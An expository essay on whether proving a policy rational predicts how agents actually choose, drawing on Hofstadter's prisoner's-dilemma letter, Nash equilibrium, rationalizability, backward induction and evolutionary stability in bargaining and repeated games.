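# Does Showing That a Policy Is Rational Predict What Agents Will Do?

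## What does it mean to show that a policy is rational, and what else does a prediction need?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose, such as chess, elections, wage bargaining and arms races. Decision theory deals with a single agent facing an uncertain world. Researchers in both fields prove results about which choices are rational, and they often go on to expect that real agents will make those choices. Besides the proof, that expectation needs premises about the agents, which hold in some cases and fail in others.

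A small experiment from 1983 shows the gap between proving that a policy is rational and predicting what people will do. In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each had to answer C, for "cooperate", or D, for "defect", without consulting anyone, and that answer would be played against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5, and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter thought he could prove that a rational person would answer C. He reasoned that all twenty faced the same problem, so sound reasoning would lead them all to the same letter, and twenty Cs would earn each friend $57, while twenty Ds would earn each only $19. He expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated.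 The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Some of the defectors had a proof too. David Policansky pointed out that D pays more than C whatever anyone else does, which is the standard game-theoretic argument for defecting. But predicting from this proof that everyone would defect would have been wrong about six of the twenty people. The most accurate forecast came from Scott Buresh, another of the friends, who made it without settling what was rational. He noticed that he himself wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and guessed that six or seven people would cooperate.

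### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

The agents in a game are its players. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule for what a player does in each situation it may face, including situations that following the rule would prevent. In a game with a single move, like Hofstadter's, the policy is just the move.

A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen (2010), in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, count among the field's most important principles that payoffs include every consideration that may affect a player's choice. If a player cares about the other's welfare, or would feel guilty about winning, the payoffs must reflect that. Only the player's beliefs are left out. To measure payoffs, theorists imagine offering the player a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery between the best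 outcome and the worst. The middling outcome's value is set by the chance of winning at which the player is indifferent between the two. Theorists can average these numbers over uncertain outcomes, but can't use them to compare one player's 5 with another's.

A player's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to what the others will do. A policy's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities under these beliefs, and a best reply is a policy with the highest expected payoff. A strictly dominated policy does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, put this as an announcement test in which nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced their policies at the same moment.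 The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between moves.

Two small games show what these concepts can and can't settle. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player version of Hofstadter's game, with payoffs instead of dollars. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

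| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, which is positive for any *q*. So cooperation is strictly dominated and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. The calculation uses the same *q* for both moves, and Hofstadter rejected that assumption. He held that a rational player's choice is a sign of what every other rational player will choose, which leaves only the two outcomes in which both make the same move.

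According to Holt and Roth, the prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that the Nash equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and added the story about two prisoners.

In the demand game, two agents divide a pie of 10. Each claims 2, 5 or 8 without knowing the other's claim. If the claims total at most 10, each agent gets what it claimed. Otherwise both get nothing.

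| | Claim 2 | Claim 5 | Claim 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Claim 5** | 5, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Claim 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Leaving random choice aside, this game has three equilibria: 2 and 8, 5 and 5, and 8 and 2. At 2 and 8, the player with 2 would get nothing by asking for more, because any higher claim pushes the total over 10, and the player with 8 could only ask for less. At 5 and 5, a player who switched to 8 would get nothing, and a player who switched to 2 would lose 3. Every other pair of claims adds up to either less than 10, so somebody gains by raising a claim, or more than 10, so somebody gains by lowering one.

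### Advice and forecast

Solving a game means picking out one or more of its outcomes by a general rule, such as "look for the Nash equilibria". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes between reading a solution as a recommendation about what the players should do and reading it as a prediction of what they will do.

Equilibrium can be defended as advice. Suppose a consultant advises all the players of a game at once. Holt and Roth observe that if the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one client would do better to ignore it when the others follow theirs. This argument does not address what people do without a consultant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that people will not necessarily behave as they ought to, so there is little sense in testing a claim about rationality by experiment. Hofstadter's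 fourteen defectors are very good evidence against his forecast, but they are no evidence against his argument as advice, which can fail only on its logic.

Decision theory also has both a normative and an empirical use. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, notes that it recommends rational action when used normatively, but assumes rational action when used empirically, which is a strong idealization. Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, complain that researchers often confuse the two uses, and that this weakens both their prescriptions and their predictions.

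There is still good reason to hope that advice and forecast will coincide. Many forecasts about people become less accurate once published, because some people who hear that others will behave foolishly change their own behaviour to profit from it. A forecast of equilibrium play avoids this problem. If every player expects the others to do as the theorist says, none of them gains by doing anything else, so the forecast survives publication. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen accept this advantage but warn against giving it too much weight, given how people behave in laboratory experiments. The demand game shows another limit, since a published forecast of either 5 and 5 or 8 and 2 would hold up if everybody believed it. Stability under publication therefore shows that a forecast could come true, but doesn't give us a reason to expect that it will.

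### From advice to forecast

Holt and Roth say that for advice to become a prediction, the players must be close enough to "perfectly rational" to make every necessary calculation and so derive the advice themselves. This condition combines five premises.

- The payoffs in the model are what the agent in fact cares about.
- The agent's beliefs about the others make the policy a best reply.
- No rival policy is equally rational.
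- The agent can find the policy.
- The agent carries it out when the time comes.

In his letter, Hofstadter told his friends to aim only at making as much money as possible for themselves, but some of them cared about other things too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated, saying that he would be happier spending $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want an international journal to list him as a defector. The dollar amounts were therefore not their payoffs. A game theorist can fairly reply that the two were not playing a prisoner's dilemma, so their choices do not count against the proof that defection is rational in one.

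The reply is correct, but it doesn't help predict choices if the theorist fills in the payoffs after seeing what the agent did. Brenner cooperated, playing against five other cooperators and fourteen defectors. He earned $15 and would have earned $39 by defecting. If we suppose that his good name was worth more than $24 to him, his choice was rational. Had he defected, we could have supposed that it was worth less, and that choice would have been rational too. Some set of payoffs will fit any choice, so showing that a choice fits some set of payoffs doesn't tell us which choice to expect. John Harsanyi, a leading game theorist, accepted this. In a 1966 passage that Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen quote, he called game theory "a purely formal theory lacking empirical content" and said that it gains content only with specific assumptions about what people prefer.

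Many economists try to supply that content by inferring an agent's preferences from its choices, an approach known as revealed preference, but this works poorly in games. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose objections Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen set out, points out that a player may pick an outcome in revenge for the other player's previous move and pick differently when no such move came first. Offering the same options outside the game therefore doesn't measure the preferences the player has within it. Inside the game, a player never gets to choose between outcomes on different branches, so no choice can reveal how the player ranks them. The economist Jörgen Weibull adds that experimenters usually specify the rules to their subjects carefully but assume what the subjects want.

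A forecaster can fix the payoffs beforehand, using separate evidence, and then treat a choice that conflicts with them as evidence that they are wrong. If Brenner was protecting his reputation, he should defect in the same game once somebody guarantees him anonymity, and that prediction could fail. The principle that payoffs include everything the agent cares about is harmless when proving theorems, but a forecaster who relies on it has to find out what the agent cares about before the game starts.

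Even if the payoffs are right, the agent's beliefs can change which policy is rational. In the demand game, a claim of 2 always brings in 2, a claim of 5 brings in 5 unless the other agent claims 8, and a claim of 8 brings in 8 only if the other claims 2. Suppose an agent puts the chances that the other will claim 2, 5 or 8 at 30, 50 and 20 percent. Its expected payoffs from claiming 2, 5 and 8 are then 2, 4 and 2.4, so it should claim 5. If it puts the chances at 10, 20 and 70 percent, the expected payoffs are 2, 1.5 and 0.8, so it should claim 2.

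Kadane and Larkey argued that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine where these chances should come from. According to Levi's *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they held that whether the other players are rational, what they want and what they believe are empirical questions, and that a player should use whatever evidence it has. On that view, perfectly rational players need not reach an equilibrium. Harsanyi (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. How useful this information is depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma an agent doesn't need it, because defecting is the best reply to every belief. In the demand game it rules out nothing, because each claim is the best reply to some claim that a rational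 opponent could make. Theorists call policies that pass this kind of test rationalizable.

The demand game also violates the premise that only one policy is rational. One can prove that claiming 5 is rational for an agent who expects the other to claim 5, and that claiming 8 is rational for an agent who expects the other to claim 2. To predict play, one would have to know which equilibrium the agents expect, which is the problem of equilibrium selection. More than one policy can also count as rational because standards of rationality differ. Hofstadter and Policansky agreed on the rules and the dollar amounts but derived opposite answers. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen conclude that game theory offers a menu of tools rather than one universal notion of rationality, and that the modeler decides by intuition which kind of rationality to attribute to the players. An agent may have been built or brought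 up to follow a different kind from the one the modeler chose.

An agent may be unable to find the rational policy even when it provably exists. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that chess has a solution, but players still check a few likely lines and judge the resulting positions by rules of thumb.

The agent must then act on what it found, and Hofstadter gives a case in which this is hard. A rich eccentric promises twenty people that if exactly one of them sends in their name, that person will win a billion dollars. They cannot communicate. If all twenty use the same policy, the best one is to roll a twenty-sided die and send in one's name only if a particular number comes up, which gives each person a chance of just under 2 percent. Someone whose roll tells them not to send their name is certain to lose if they obey it. If they cheat while the other nineteen follow the policy, they win with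 a probability of 0.95 to the power of 19, about 38 percent. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the die never truly decided to abide by it. He then imagines, for ordinary humans, a button that rolls the die and immediately sends or withholds the name, with no way to step in. The button is a commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later act whether or not it will then want to perform it. It would be rash to predict that twenty people will follow the policy without knowing whether they have such a button.

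People can also agree with an argument and still not act on it. The economist Reinhard Selten studied a game in which a chain store must decide, town by town, whether to fight each new local competitor. Reasoning backwards from the last town shows that the store should never fight. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Selten reports that mathematically trained people saw that the argument was valid but refused to be guided by it, and that he did the same.

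### Getting there without reasoning

All five premises describe an agent that reasons its way to a policy. Agents can also arrive at one with little or no thought. People drop what worked badly last time and copy neighbours who do well. Animals with a successful inherited behaviour leave more offspring. A training process can repeatedly adjust a computer program to raise its score. Holt and Roth describe a second way to use the Nash equilibrium in prediction, as a possible resting point of such an adjustment. The biological version does not require any assumption of rationality.

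A prediction based on an adjustment process does not require the agent to have correct beliefs about its rivals or the ability to calculate. It does require the payoffs to describe what the process rewards, which can differ from anything the agent wants. In the biological models, for example, a payoff is a rate of reproduction. The process must also repeat enough times and settle down, which some adjustment processes never do. Holt and Roth find that in some experimental games behaviour converges quickly to equilibrium as players gain experience, while in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long they play.

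## If everyone is rational and believes the others are, what can be predicted?

Harsanyi thought that players who know each other to be rational know something important. Two economists independently established how much follows from that knowledge. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, began with two premises. The first is that each agent assigns probabilities to the others' choices and picks a best reply. The second is common belief in rationality, which means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information, and reached the same answer.

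We can predict that each agent will choose a rationalizable policy. A policy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others that gives positive probability only to policies that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. An agent that chose any other policy would have to hold a belief that contradicts something it knows. Every rationalizable policy is supported by a consistent chain of beliefs, so Bernheim concludes that rationality alone gives no reason to rule any of them out.

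In a two-player game, one can find these policies by deleting every strictly dominated policy, including those dominated only by a random mix of other policies. This may leave other policies strictly dominated in the smaller game, so one repeats the deletion until no strictly dominated policies remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, in which Ann chooses the row and Bob chooses the column.

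| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Right always pays Bob 0 and Left always pays him more, so a rational Bob never plays Right. Ann has reason to play Bottom only if Bob might play Right, in which case it pays her 4. If she believes that Bob is rational, she expects him to play Left or Centre, and she won't play Bottom because both her other rows pay more against either. No more policies can be ruled out after that, because each remaining policy is a best reply to another one. Common belief in rationality therefore rules out five of the nine outcomes but gives no way to choose among the other four, two of which pay both players only 1.

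### Three defensible claims

In the demand game no claim is strictly dominated, so none is deleted. Each claim is the best reply to some claim: 2 to 8, 5 to 5, and 8 to 2. An agent can claim 5 because it expects the other to claim 5, believes that the other expects 5 too, and so on. It can claim 8 because it expects the other to claim 2, believes that the other expects it to claim 8, believes that the other thinks it expects 2, and so on, alternating between 2 and 8. An agent that claims 2 can hold the same alternating beliefs, starting with the expectation that the other will claim 8. All nine pairs of claims are therefore compatible with common belief in rationality, including the pair in which both agents claim 8.

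Suppose each agent thinks the other will claim 2, 5 or 8 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Claiming 8 is then worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, claiming 5 is worth (0.6 + 0.3) × 5 = 4.5, and claiming 2 is worth 2. Both agents rationally claim 8, so both get nothing.

This can happen without either agent doubting the other's rationality. Each can believe that the other is probably sure of facing a claim of 8, and so will claim 2. Each can also assign probability 0.3 to an opponent who is sure of facing a claim of 5, and so will claim 5. The remaining possibility, with probability 0.1, is an opponent who has the same beliefs as the agent itself, and so will claim 8. All these possible opponents are rational and believe that they face somebody rational. Each agent actually faced the kind of opponent it thought least likely. Claiming 8 was rational ex ante, given what the agent knew when it chose, although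 the outcome made it a disaster ex post.

Small differences in belief also matter. If both agents moved seven points of probability from 8 to 5, the chances would be 60, 37 and 3 percent. Claiming 5 would then be worth 4.85, and the agents would split the pie equally. A forecaster who knew that both were rational, and knew their beliefs to within ten points, could not tell an even split from a total loss. (Agents that could bind themselves to a claim in advance would be playing a different game.)

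Even a game with only one equilibrium can leave room for other rational choices, as an example constructed by Bernheim shows. Two players, A and B, have four policies each, and the equilibrium gives each of them a payoff of 3. A can justify its first policy by expecting B to play its third. B would play its third if it expected A's third, A would play its third if it expected B's first, and B would play its first if it expected A's first, which brings the chain back to where it started. If both players keep to their first and third policies and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, which is more than they get at the equilibrium.

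Bernheim credits the economist Mark Machina with a starker example. Two players each name a positive whole number, and the one with the lower number wins 1 from the other. A player who names 1 can never lose. Yet every number is rationalizable, because 50 is a best reply to 51, 51 is a best reply to 52, and so on without end. Bernheim regards having so many rationalizable policies as a severe problem for prediction.

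### What equilibrium requires

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know to be in equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational and knows its own payoffs and what the others will choose. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, because each player's choice is a best reply to what the others do.

Players usually have only a conjecture about the others, meaning a set of probabilities for what they will choose. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows three things:

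- both players' payoffs,
- that the other is rational,
- the other's conjecture.

To prove this, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might make a certain choice. He knows what she wants, that she is rational, and what she expects him to do, so the choice must be a best reply to what she expects. The same reasoning applies to the choices she thinks he might make. The proof doesn't require an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

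The two agents who both claimed 8 did not meet the last condition. If each had known the other's conjecture, each could have calculated that the other would claim 8, and neither could have given that claim a probability of only 0.1.

Even when all the conditions hold, the outcome can be bad. Suppose each agent believes the other will claim 2 with probability 1/4 and 8 with probability 3/4, and both know this. Claiming 2 and claiming 8 then each have an expected value of 2, while claiming 5 has an expected value of only 1.25. These conjectures form an equilibrium in which each agent is indifferent between claiming 2 and claiming 8, so both may claim 8 and get nothing.

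With three or more players, everyone must still know the payoffs and know that all are rational, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players must also have a common prior, meaning their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

An example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows that, without a common prior, rational players can be out of equilibrium even when the game and their beliefs about each other's choices are common knowledge. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. She wins if the coins match and he wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In the only equilibrium, the coins behave like independent tosses, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. But suppose he thinks the coins will match three times in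 four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him and he takes it, even though he agrees with the others that each coin, taken singly, is as likely to show heads as tails.

Bernheim would not allow Matt's belief, on the ground that separate agents cannot affect each other's choices. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks this objection confuses causes with evidence. If Rowena and Colin learned the game from the same teacher, one's choice is evidence of what the other will do, even though neither influences the other. This seems right, and it means that even rational players who know one another's thoughts can fail to reach equilibrium.

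Requiring correct beliefs is a much stronger condition than requiring rationality. An agent can be rational on its own, by making its choice fit its beliefs. Whether those beliefs are correct depends on what other people are thinking, and in a game of simultaneous moves the agent must choose before the game gives it any evidence of that. Common belief in rationality does not ensure that beliefs are correct, so it is not sufficient for equilibrium, as the demand game shows. It is also not necessary, because two drivers who each know that the other will keep to the right are in equilibrium even if each believes the other is irrational.

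Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others will do is "undoubtedly a strong assumption". They suggest that someone might at least know another's conjecture, as when a car buyer has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but they do not want to make too much of this example.

### Where expectations come from

Stalnaker (1996), in a passage from *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, denies that games need a special concept of rationality. He counts other agents' actions, like the weather or an accident, among the "facts about an uncertain world". The agents' payoffs and rationality matter, in his view, only as evidence about what they will do. This is close to Kadane and Larkey's position. On this view, a forecaster has to find out what the agents expect of each other and can't deduce it from the payoffs.

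The best way to defend equilibrium as a forecast is to accept this and identify what aligns players' expectations. Bernheim considers players who talk beforehand and reach an agreement that nobody can enforce. As with a consultant's advice, everyone has a reason to keep to the agreement only if it is an equilibrium. A player might still rationally deviate for fear that the other will, but Bernheim finds this improbable.

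A long-standing custom can shape people's expectations as an agreement would. When everybody knows that people here drive on the right, a driver has excellent evidence about what the oncoming driver will do. Equilibrium is a good forecast in such cases, and most of the support for it comes from local history. The case for predicting equilibrium is much weaker when strangers meet only once. Bernheim suspects that it may be more accurate to assume that real economic agents try to outsmart one another than that they all see equilibrium as the obvious choice.

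### Reasoning from the end

Bernheim argues that playing the same game many times does not supply the missing history if the players know they will meet again, because they are then playing a single larger game whose policies cover the whole series. For some repeated games, an argument appears to yield a definite prediction.

Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round 99 can change this, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each player ends up with a total payoff of 100, while steady cooperation would have given each 300. This method of solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction, and Selten applied it to his chain store game.

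The standard test case is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal devised in the early 1980s. Ann and Bob take turns, and each may stop the game or let it continue. The following table shows the payoffs for a six-move version, based on those in Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

| Who stops | Ann, move 1 | Bob, move 2 | Ann, move 3 | Bob, move 4 | Ann, move 5 | Bob, move 6 | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
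| **Ann gets** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| **Bob gets** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

At move 6, Bob gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so he stops. Ann foresees this at move 5, where she gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so she stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, because a player who continues gets 1 less if the other stops next. Ann therefore stops at move 1. She gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although they could have had 8 and 7.

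### What to believe after a surprise

The argument depends on what Bob would do at move 2. But if the argument is right, a rational Ann never lets him get there. So if he finds himself at move 2, at least one of his beliefs was false, and he has to decide which.

Bob may think that Ann continued by mistake and will stop next time, in which case he should stop and take his 4. Or he may think that she tends to continue. If he continues, he gets 3 if she stops at move 3, and if she continues again, he can stop at move 4 and get 6. He should therefore continue if he thinks the chance that she will continue is more than one in three. Ann can anticipate this. She gets 2 if she stops at move 1. If she continues, she gets 1 if Bob stops and can get 4 if he continues, so she too should continue if she thinks the chance that he will continue is more than one in three. A rational Ann might therefore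 continue because she expects her move to confuse Bob.

The economist Binmore, who questioned backward induction in a 1987 paper, holds that rational players need not follow it once someone has departed from it. Others go further and claim that the assumptions are inconsistent. Suppose the game ended with Ann's second move. Backward induction would then require only that both players are rational, that each knows the other is, and that Ann knows that Bob knows she is. If Bob also knows everything that Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop at once, so he cannot reason consistently about making a move himself. In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that backward induction does not require common knowledge of rationality.

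The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, then play follows backward induction. Stalnaker proved that it need not. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern 2016) shows that both theorems are correct, because the two men interpret "if play reached this move" differently. Both require players to be rational at every move, including moves that play never reaches. Aumann judges Bob's choice at move 2 by what Bob knows at the start, including that play will not reach move 2, whereas Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if play did reach it.

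In his 1998 paper, Aumann assumes only that players in the centipede game choose rationally at the moves they reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start. He assumes nothing about what they would do at moves they don't reach. Suppose play could get as far as move 5, and everybody knows it will go no further. At move 4, Bob then knows that he will get 5 if he continues and 6 if he stops. He stops, so play can't reach move 5. The same reasoning shows that no move after the first can be the last one reached, so play ends at the first move.

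This proof is sound, but by knowledge Aumann means absolute certainty, and he says that belief with probability 1 is not enough. Someone who knows something in this sense cannot be mistaken, so they never have to decide what to think after a surprise. Real agents have only beliefs, and Bob can be sure that Ann will stop and still be wrong. Binmore later accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim holds if "knowledge" is interpreted suitably. For a forecaster, the critics have the stronger case, because the theorem applies only to agents who could never be surprised.

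*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Winter, 1994) shows that, for players to follow backward induction, each needs to know only that the players will be rational at later moves, whatever they did at earlier ones. Bob could then treat Ann's first move as a slip, which is reasonable after one surprise. But in a longer centipede game, Ann might continue twenty times in a row, and Bob would still have to be certain that she was about to stop.

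### A small doubt about the other player

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium, yet people in experiments often cooperate. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this without giving up rationality by supposing that a player is slightly unsure of the other's options, motives or behaviour. In the best-known version, one player thinks the other might be following tit for tat, a policy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

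A simplified calculation shows how little doubt is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Ann and Bob will play 100 rounds with the payoffs used earlier, and Ann thinks that Bob either follows tit for tat or always defects. If she always defects, she earns 104 against tit for tat (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others) and 100 against constant defection. If she instead cooperates until Bob defects, and defects in the last round in any case, she earns 302 against tit for tat and 99 against constant defection. Cooperating therefore gains her 198 if Bob follows tit for tat and loses her 1 if he always defects, so it is better if the chance of tit for tat is above 1 in 199, or about half a percent. With only ten rounds, the chance would have to be above 1 in 19.

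Ann's doubt also changes what a rational Bob should do, even though he knows he is not bound to tit for tat. If he defects early, he reveals that he is not bound to it, and Ann defects from then on. If he behaves as a tit-for-tat player would, he earns 3 a round. So he imitates one until few rounds are left, and Ann has more reason to cooperate because even a rational Bob will. Near the end, the remaining gains are too small to be worth protecting, and cooperation breaks down. Andreoni and Miller later tested this model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

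Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation in equilibrium. It also proves that, with such a departure, players who repeat any game can come close, in equilibrium, to any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. A forecaster who adds a realistic doubt to the model can therefore explain why rational players might cooperate for a long time, but no longer has a single outcome to predict.

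## What happens when several strategies are stable?

Backward induction has to start from the last round, but real agents often don't know in advance which round that will be. Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and after every round there is a fixed chance *d* of another. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *d*), which is ten if *d* is 0.9.

One policy, which game theorists call grim trigger, is to cooperate until either player defects and then defect in every later round. If Bob follows it, Ann can cooperate throughout and expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). If she defects, she gets 5 at once, but Bob then defects in every later round, so she can get at most 1 in each of them and expect a total of at most 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *d* shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means *d* is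 at least 1/2. The comparison is the same in every later round because the chance of another round never changes. So if *d* is at least 1/2, grim trigger is a best reply to itself, and two players who follow it are in equilibrium.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at any *d*, and this proof does not count against it. If Bob will defect whatever Ann does, she loses 1 in each round she cooperates and gains nothing in return. When *d* is 0.9, two grim-trigger players can each expect 30 and two permanent defectors 10, and no player in either pair would do better by switching strategies.

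Some equilibria are lopsided. Suppose Bob cooperates in every round while Ann defects in the odd-numbered ones, and both switch to permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. Over each two rounds Ann earns 8 and Bob 3. Permanent defection would earn Bob only 2, and when *d* is 0.9 neither player gains by breaking the pattern. The general result is the folk theorem, which García and van Veelen (2018) state for the prisoner's dilemma in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*. If the chance of continuing is high enough, any pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least what mutual defection would give them can arise in equilibrium. (Some pattern of play must be able to produce those averages.) The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", as quoted in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated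 Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016).

### Dividing a pie in a population

Imitation or inheritance might eliminate some of these equilibria. The biologist John Maynard Smith supplied the standard test, which assumes a large population whose members meet at random in pairs, and in which policies that earn more become more common. A policy is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, once nearly everyone follows it, it earns strictly more than any rare alternative.

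To state this exactly, let E(X, Y) be what policy X earns against policy Y. X is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative Y, one of these conditions holds:

- E(X, X) > E(Y, X), or
- E(X, X) = E(Y, X) and E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y).

The condition with the equals sign covers newcomers who do as well against residents as residents do against each other. Their share of the population still shrinks if residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

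In the demand game, claiming 5 is evolutionarily stable, because it is the only best reply to a claim of 5.

Now suppose that three quarters of the population claim 8 and one quarter claim 2. Both claims then average 2, as they did for the two agents who expected them from each other with the same probabilities. If claims of 8 became more common, they would average less than 2 and decline, and if they became rarer, they would average more than 2 and recover. A newcomer that claims 5 averages only 1.25, so its policy dies out. This mixture is therefore stable too, even though both sides claim 8 and get nothing in nine of every sixteen meetings.

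The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a version of this game with demands of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 of the pie. Besides fair division, the other stable outcome is a population where half demand 1/3 and half demand 2/3, and both groups average 1/3. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, populations that start from randomly chosen proportions in such bargaining models reach fair division about 62 percent of the time. That would be the probability of a real society becoming fair only if real societies started from proportions chosen the same way, and there is no particular reason to think they do.

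The result also depends on who meets whom. In *Bargaining with neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) placed players on a grid, where they bargained with those nearby and imitated successful players. Fair division nearly always took over, and quickly. Clustering helps players who claim 5 because they do well against each other. Suppose newcomers claiming 5 entered the population of 8s and 2s, and each met another newcomer one time in five and otherwise met residents at random. They would average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2, the same as the residents. With any more clustering, they would do better than the residents and their policy would spread.

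Critics have changed other parts of the model. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* argues that the results are very different if the dispositions have a genetic basis. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* responds to another group of critics with a spatial model that reaches fair division more reliably than Skyrms's model or the critics' own. To choose among these models, a forecaster has to know how people meet and how behaviour passes from one person to another, information that the payoffs don't include.

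### Drift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When everyone in a population claims 5, rare alternatives cannot spread because each earns strictly less. No pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, has this protection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) established this in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, and their result cast doubt on earlier claims that evolution favours reciprocal cooperation.

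A policy for a repeated game covers situations that never arise while everyone follows it. When everyone plays tit for tat, nobody defects, so nobody finds out how anyone else would respond to a defection. A newcomer who always cooperates earns exactly what the residents earn, against them and against others like itself, so tit for tat meets neither of Maynard Smith's conditions. No pure strategy meets them, because a variant that differs only in a situation that never comes up always earns the same.

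Such newcomers earn no more than anyone else, but chance alone can make them common, and a different policy can then invade. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. Suppose *d* is 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. In a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, everyone can expect to earn 30. A permanent defector can expect 14 from a tit-for-tat player (5 in the first round, then 1 a round) and 50 from an unconditional cooperator. It therefore does better than the residents once more than 4/9 of them are unconditional cooperators.

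Defection can collapse in the same way. In a population of permanent defectors, a policy that defects first and then copies the partner's last move also always defects, so it can spread by chance. Once about a tenth of the residents follow this policy, a newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies after that will do better than the residents. It loses a little to each permanent defector but establishes lasting cooperation with each resident that copies.

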